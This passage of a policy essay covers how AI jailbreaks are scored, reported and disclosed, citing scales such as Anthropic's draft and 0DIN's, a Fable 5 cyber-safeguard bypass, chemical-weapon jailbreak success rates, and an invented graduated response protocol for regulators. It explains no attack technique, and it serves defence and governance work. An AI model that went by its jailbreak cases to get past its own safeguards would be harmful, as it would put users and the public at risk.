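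Adding points is easier to defend than this example suggests. If each extra point on any axis triples the expected harm, adding points is the same as multiplying harm, and a jailbreak with 4 points is 3⁴ = 81 times as serious as one with none. This interpretation fits Anthropic's description of the levels as exponential. Multiplication also explains the special rule for capability gain, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. But it isn't obvious why a point for discoverability should multiply the harm by as much as a point for capability gain.

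Simple addition can still be good enough for sorting a queue of reports. The developers of Drupal, a popular program for running websites, rate each security flaw from 0 to 25 by adding six scores, then divide the range into five bands (*Security risk levels defined*). The stakes are much higher when a rating might lead a government to take a model offline. The designers of CVSS avoided the problem with addition by asking experts to compare whole cases. Anthropic and its partners could do the same with a few dozen past jailbreaks, then adjust the points until the totals match the experts' ranking.

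### What the scale leaves out

The draft covers only cyber attacks, so it can't be used to rate the chemical weapon instructions that Barton-Cooper reported. Developers can't reuse it unchanged for biology or chemistry, because its questions about vulnerabilities and exploits would not apply. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests protections against chemical and biological misuse. In its November results, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing models, but not for rating how serious a particular jailbreak is.

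The scale also doesn't account for where a model is deployed. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems on its own. The same jailbreak could embarrass the company in the first case and shut it down in the second. SSVC handles this by factoring in the affected system, and a jailbreak scale could too.

### Rival scales and a November proposal

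0DIN had its own scale before the Fable 5 dispute. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher rating to a technique that works on more models from more companies, and to one that a user can easily adapt to new purposes. According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), 0DIN extended the scale in March 2026 to subjects including illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. 0DIN gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden content a model produces, and uses these scores in an overall rating from 0 to 10.

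0DIN's scale is broader than Anthropic's and easier to automate, but it measures the amount of forbidden content, which is a weak guide to danger. A model that recites a long recipe found in every library could score well above one that gives an expert a single crucial correction. Anthropic's scale would probably rank these two correctly if it covered chemistry. 0DIN also counts how many companies' models a technique affects, which matters a lot when deciding whom to warn.

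OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System covers jailbreaks and other attacks, such as those that corrupt a model's training data. It had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it, and it already uses parts of SSVC. Its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's July draft. If competitors agreed on one system, it would be harder for each to use its own definition of "severe", but they would still be writing the rules for their own products.

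### Getting a report to someone who can act

A jailbreak report has to reach the right people before they can score it. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI screenshots of its model's most harmful answers and received only an automated reply. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

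Google argued that such programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. It relied on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and could flag a harmful answer but not explain the technique that produced it. They also disagree that fixes must take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

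OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if the jailbreaks come from researchers they have accepted. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to discuss their findings without permission. Secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is fixed, but Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed, when secrecy mostly protects the company. A researcher who finds that the same prompt works on a competitor's model may not be free to tell the competitor.

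Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the June order, not to any difference in danger.

Developers exchange some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have shared collections of jailbreaks with one another. This helps them fix their models but doesn't give independent researchers anywhere to send a finding.

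Four days before Commerce lifted its order on Fable 5, the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place and assess their severity. It also wanted CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose instead that an independent organisation receive and grade reports, notify the government and every affected developer at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs.

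The CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to the centre. The tool is still at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports.

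## Agreeing the steps in advance

Developers can ignore reports sent through FLARE-AI because they have never promised to act on them. Governments have also made few such promises. After each serious disclosure, officials have to work out who should act, how strongly and for how long, while the affected company defends its product. A graduated response protocol settles these questions in advance by setting out the steps for each level of severity, who decides on them, their deadlines and the conditions for ending them. Agreement is easier before a disclosure because nobody knows whose product the next report will concern.

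### The parts of a protocol

A protocol needs at least eight parts. The last column of the table shows what happened in earlier cases that lacked them.

| Part | Why it matters | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Everyone can tell when the protocol applies | Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether a narrow bypass was serious |
| Independent verification | Officials don't have to rely on the finder or the developer | Nobody has shown that the government compared Fable 5 with other models before its order |
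| A step for each level | A minor finding gets a mild response | Officials went from a request to a worldwide licence requirement in an afternoon |
| A named decision-maker | One person answers for the decision | The Treasury, the White House, the NSA and Commerce all had a part in June |
| A time limit | The measure ends unless someone justifies it again | Tuberculosis researchers waited 16 months for a decision |
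| Evidence for the affected party | It can correct a mistake or fix the flaw | Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| An appeal | Someone else can overturn a bad decision | OpenAI had no order to challenge when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 |
| Conditions for ending the measure | The affected party knows what it has to do | Lutnick did not say in advance what would lift the controls |

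The parts also have to fit together. If a restriction lasts seven days and the test takes three weeks, officials will have to renew the restriction twice before they have a result. A company also needs to see the evidence before it appeals, or the appeal will be of little use.

### The cryptography review of 1980

Academic cryptographers and the NSA agreed on a simple protocol around 1980, after disputes over secrecy. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the papers. The following spring the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device he had invented secret or face a $10,000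 fine and two years in prison. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the office gave no reasons and no end date, and did not tell Davida whether he could appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education brought the two sides together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

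The group instead recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser the other three, so the agency's appointees would be in the minority. Nobody would have to accept the result.

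By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It found a security problem in two, and Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with how those cases ended. This is good evidence that the review did little harm to research, but weaker evidence that it protected any secrets, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to send the paper. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would become the first step towards a compulsory one.

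The National Science Foundation used a firmer rule for research it funded. Its 1980 grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman required him to hold back any results that might need to be classified, but allowed him to publish if the government did not finish its review within 60 days. The clause put the risk of a slow review on the government, unlike the suspension of biology grants in 2025.

Wallerstein doubted that the model would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research as a whole is much too large for such an arrangement, but the group of companies that build frontier models is small enough.

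### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

Coordinated disclosure has lasted longer than most voluntary arrangements, mainly because the finder can enforce it alone. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw under its *90+30 policy*. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90. A maker that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days instead of 90.

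The software maker knows all this on the first day, and Project Zero doesn't need anyone's permission to publish. Project Zero (2019) described its deadlines as a way to set expectations and give software makers a clear incentive to improve. The threat of publication would be much weaker if a committee had to approve each one.

In *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), however, Project Zero announced that its 90-day timeline was "clearly insufficient" now that attackers also use AI. Attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so delaying disclosure for 30 days after a fix no longer protects users. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich writes that the parts of the policy that require negotiation, such as deciding whether a software maker qualifies for extra time, are becoming unmanageable. Project Zero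 will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Announcing both dates in advance gives software makers more than a year to speed up their fixes.

Anthropic's shorter deadlines also begin in January. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to contacting an outside coordinator if a maintainer does not answer within 15 days. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about how severe a flaw is, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view unless it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. This is sensible, because the maintainer knows the software best and evidence of attacks is harder to dispute.

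A finder can also fail to keep its own deadline. 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, mentions serious flaws that Anthropic had not published even though the old 90-day limit had passed. Their maintainers will get another 30 days. Publishing unfixed flaws while volunteers were overwhelmed might well have done more harm, but a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without publication will take the next one less seriously.

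Some evidence also weighs against hurrying. A VulnCheck analysis reported by CyberScoop found that flaws discovered by AI in the first half of 2026 were no more likely to be exploited than other flaws. However, like VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's findings, the analysis covers only flaws already on the public record.

### Flaws that the government keeps

Intelligence agencies also look for software flaws, and sometimes keep them secret so that they can break into foreign computers, which leaves everyone who uses the same software exposed. The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board of intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attack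 could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the members can't agree, they vote, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials. Each year, the board has to reconsider every flaw it has kept secret.

On paper, this process has more of the eight parts than any process the government has for AI models. Its main weakness is that agencies can bypass it. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a locked iPhone and then said it could not submit the flaw for review, because it had not bought the technical details. The charter still makes an exception for flaws covered by agreements with private sellers. Outsiders also see almost none of the decisions, so they can't tell whether the board usually favours defence or attack.

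A wrong decision can do great harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using a leaked NSA tool, which exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept secret for years.

AI models will make this process harder to run by finding many more flaws. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the former NSA official Morgan Adamski predicted a debate over whether the government should disclose the flaws such models find or keep them secret, according to the newsletter *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026). A board that meets once a month can judge dozens of flaws one at a time, but not thousands. For thousands, it would need a default, such as disclosing every flaw unless a department objects within a week.

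### What AI developers have promised

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe how they test models for severe dangers and what they will do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that nine set capability thresholds and eight describe conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold.

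OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, a fixed date that keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed.

These policies contain triggers and steps, but the company usually writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to change the policy. They also mainly cover what a developer learns from its own tests. None of the nine elements METR compares is a procedure for answering an outsider's report after release, which is what Anthropic needed in June.

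Anthropic's commitments of 30 June filled part of this gap. The company promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It said it would start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and would have people monitoring its main reporting channels around the clock.

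Anthropic committed to notifying officials "quickly" but set no deadline, and it would confirm the severity itself. The government made no public promise about what it would do with a report. Anthropic could therefore keep every commitment and still receive another order like the one of 12 June.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September adds more checks. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the two-page accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino's account mentions no commitment by the companies to take a particular step when an auditor finds a problem.

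### Anthropic's delays in November

In November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

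A company can take such steps much faster than a legislature can require them, but outsiders have trouble judging them. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked how anyone could distinguish the pause from the normal gap between two training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

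The 14-day wait is closer to a protocol because it has a trigger and a fixed length. The six-week delay had no published standard that Anthropic had to meet before training, so the company alone will decide whether the delay has been long enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

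### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents by a deadline:

| Place | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act |

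The European deadlines are the most useful of these because they give officials the fastest warning of incidents that can spread. A cyber attack on a power grid may be over long before a 15-day deadline expires.

All three systems mainly cover cases where harm has happened or a developer has lost control. Amazon's finding would probably not have qualified, because it was a demonstration by a trusted partner and nobody had been hurt. The deadlines also bind only the developer. Once New York receives a report, its law does not require any official to test the model, warn anyone or make a decision by a certain date.

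### Proposals for what should follow a report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal for a national coordinator, also covers what defenders do with a report. It would have given Amazon an obvious place to send its findings. However, the plan is mostly about getting information to defenders and leaves open when the government may restrict a model.

Officials probably need a new law to require developers to get approval before releasing dangerous models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that existing emergency legislation might let the government restrict a model in a true emergency, but that a standing approval system would need authority from Congress. American courts would probably accept such a system if it gave developers a fair procedure.

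Restricting research papers would be much harder. An order that forbids publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A protocol for AI should therefore use different steps for a model on a company's servers and a paper that describes how to build one.

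Adam Conner's proposal for a temporary presidential power, with disclosure and court review, would cover the most severe level. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would operate earlier. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Neither proposal sets out levels of severity with a step and a deadline for each.

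### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is invented for illustration. Its levels and time limits are simple enough to apply to past cases, but a real protocol would need much more detail.

| Level | Trigger | Step | Who decides | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | A credible finder reports a danger | The developer or laboratory keeps its records and replies in writing | The developer or laboratory | 30 days |
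| 2. Contain | Testers confirm a small capability gain, or can't yet rule out a large one | Block one kind of request or experiment, and warn anyone exposed | The head of the testing body | 14 days |
| 3. Restrict | Testers confirm a large gain that a narrow block can't contain | Limit access to named users, or pause that class of experiments | One named cabinet secretary | 7 days |
| 4. Stop | Someone is using the capability to do serious harm, or is about to | Take the product offline or halt the research | The same secretary, with a judge's approval within 72 hours | 7 days |

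The same rules apply at every level. The finder sends one written report to the testers and the affected party at the same time, and a duty officer assigns a provisional level within an hour. The affected party can appeal to a panel of three outside experts, who answer within five days. Officials can renew a measure only if they have new evidence and publish their reasons. The measure ends as soon as the finding no longer meets the trigger, even if its set period has not run out.

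#### The Fable 5 report

Suppose that the clock starts on 11 June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive raised the bypass with officials, and that CAISI does the testing.

| | By the first hour | By the third day | By the thirtieth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Sends its report to CAISI and Anthropic | Helps CAISI reproduce the bypass | Agrees with Anthropic on what to publish |
| Anthropic | Saves its logs and makes Fable 5 refuse all security requests | Shows CAISI its comparison with other models | Has replaced the broad block with a specific fix |
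| CAISI | Assigns Level 2, because Fable 5 shares a model with Mythos 5 | Repeats the comparison and tries the bypass on difficult targets | Publishes its findings |
| Commerce | Receives a notice and takes no action | Moves to Level 3 only if CAISI finds a large gain | Has no measure in force, unless new evidence justified one |

If Anthropic's comparison was right, CAISI would have lowered the report to Level 1 on about the third day. Customers would have lost Fable 5's help with security work for a few days and kept everything else. If the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, Commerce would have limited Fable 5 to named users for a week at a time. Even that would have been less restrictive than the actual order, which also took Mythos 5 away from defenders.

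The protocol would still have had three weaknesses. CAISI could prove that the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities by using it to reach them, but failing to do so in three days would not prove that nobody else could. CAISI is also part of Commerce, so it would be testing the model for the department that wanted to restrict that model. Finally, officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion did not involve a capability gain, so it would not have triggered any level, and Commerce could have sent its letter anyway.

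#### The 2014 research pause

In the second case, we count time from July 2014, when the CDC revealed that it had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. We assume that a panel of outside scientists does the work that CAISI did in the first case.

| | By the first hour | By the third day | By the thirtieth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | Closes the laboratory involved and traces the sample | Gives the panel its accident records | Shows the panel its new procedures |
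| Panel | Assigns Level 1, because the accident revealed no new capability | Assigns Level 2 to experiments meant to make dangerous viruses spread more easily | Has judged each listed project separately |
| NIH | Receives a notice | Lists the projects that fit, leaving out vaccine strains and mouse models | Lets every project resume that the panel has not renewed |
| Scientists | Continue working | Stop only the listed experiments, and see the reasons | Resume, or have an answer to their appeal |

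This would have spared the work on MERS drugs and vaccines that the real pause covered by mistake, and no project would have waited three years for its own decision. The first hour would have made almost no difference, because the danger from a virus experiment does not grow by the hour as it can with a public AI model. A protocol for biology could therefore use longer deadlines.

To renew the pause after the first two weeks, the panel would have needed new evidence about how often viruses escape. Expert estimates differed by a factor of more than three million, and no test could have settled the question quickly. The panel would have had to either let the experiments resume without an answer or keep renewing the pause on weak evidence. A limit on renewals, after which the government must write a permanent rule, would at least have forced a decision.

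The protocol would also have worked better if it had started three years earlier, after Fouchier's announcement in September 2011, because that announcement described a new capability and the accidents of 2014 did not.

### Why a protocol might fail

Developers may hide a finding if reporting it costs them money. The best answer is to reduce that cost. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and a developer that reports promptly could receive similar treatment. Outside evaluators can also make findings harder to hide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving them the same kind of access as employees, so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

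In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning the race. Evaluators who reported to a public body and whom the company could not dismiss would answer much of this objection. But they could only report on tests that were run, so a protocol also has to specify a minimum set of tests.

Governments may break their promises, as the Trump administration did when it missed its deadline for a policy on dangerous biological research. A deadline is more reliable if something happens automatically when officials miss it, as in Adleman's grant. Only a statute would prevent a later president from cancelling the arrangement. Congress would also have to forbid officials from using other powers, such as export controls, to bypass the protocol, or at least make them explain to a judge why they had done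 so.

Companies can game a fixed trigger, which is a reason to keep the test questions secret. Triggers also go out of date, as Project Zero's 90-day deadline did. Officials can define the threshold by what an attacker gains, which stays relevant longer than a number of bits or computing operations. The European code of practice requires developers to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, so they can't stop preparing once they pass the last one. Every trigger should expire unless someone reviews it. Mark and Scher warn that American rule-making may be too slow for AI, so Congress would have to let an agency update the tests without writing a new regulation each time.

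There is no good solution for developers who stay outside the illustrative protocol. If a company publishes a model's weights, officials can't limit access to named users or take the model offline. A foreign developer can ignore the protocol. Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Amazon demonstrated with Fable 5, and no step in the protocol would have affected it. Officials can still warn people, pay for repairs and test foreign models as soon as they appear. They should also lift restrictions on domestic models once an equally capable model is freely available. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This could help both governments in an emergency, but it does not commit developers in either country to anything.

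### Whether competitors may agree to hold back

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to delay models could look like such an agreement. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement, but the lawsuit could still make companies reluctant to discuss safety with one another.

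Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. In his September essay, he had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. Sam Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

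Altman is probably right about most of what a protocol requires. Companies can exchange reports of jailbreaks without discussing prices or release dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A company that withdraws a model because a government test shows a large capability gain is not making an agreement with its competitors, even if they all face the same test.

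Amodei has the stronger case on joint delays. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies that agreed to postpone their next models for safety could expect courts to treat them the same way. Anthropic avoided this problem in November by delaying only its own training, but a company that delays alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which in Anthropic's case was six weeks. If the public wants all the companies to wait, Congress will have to require or permit a joint delay.
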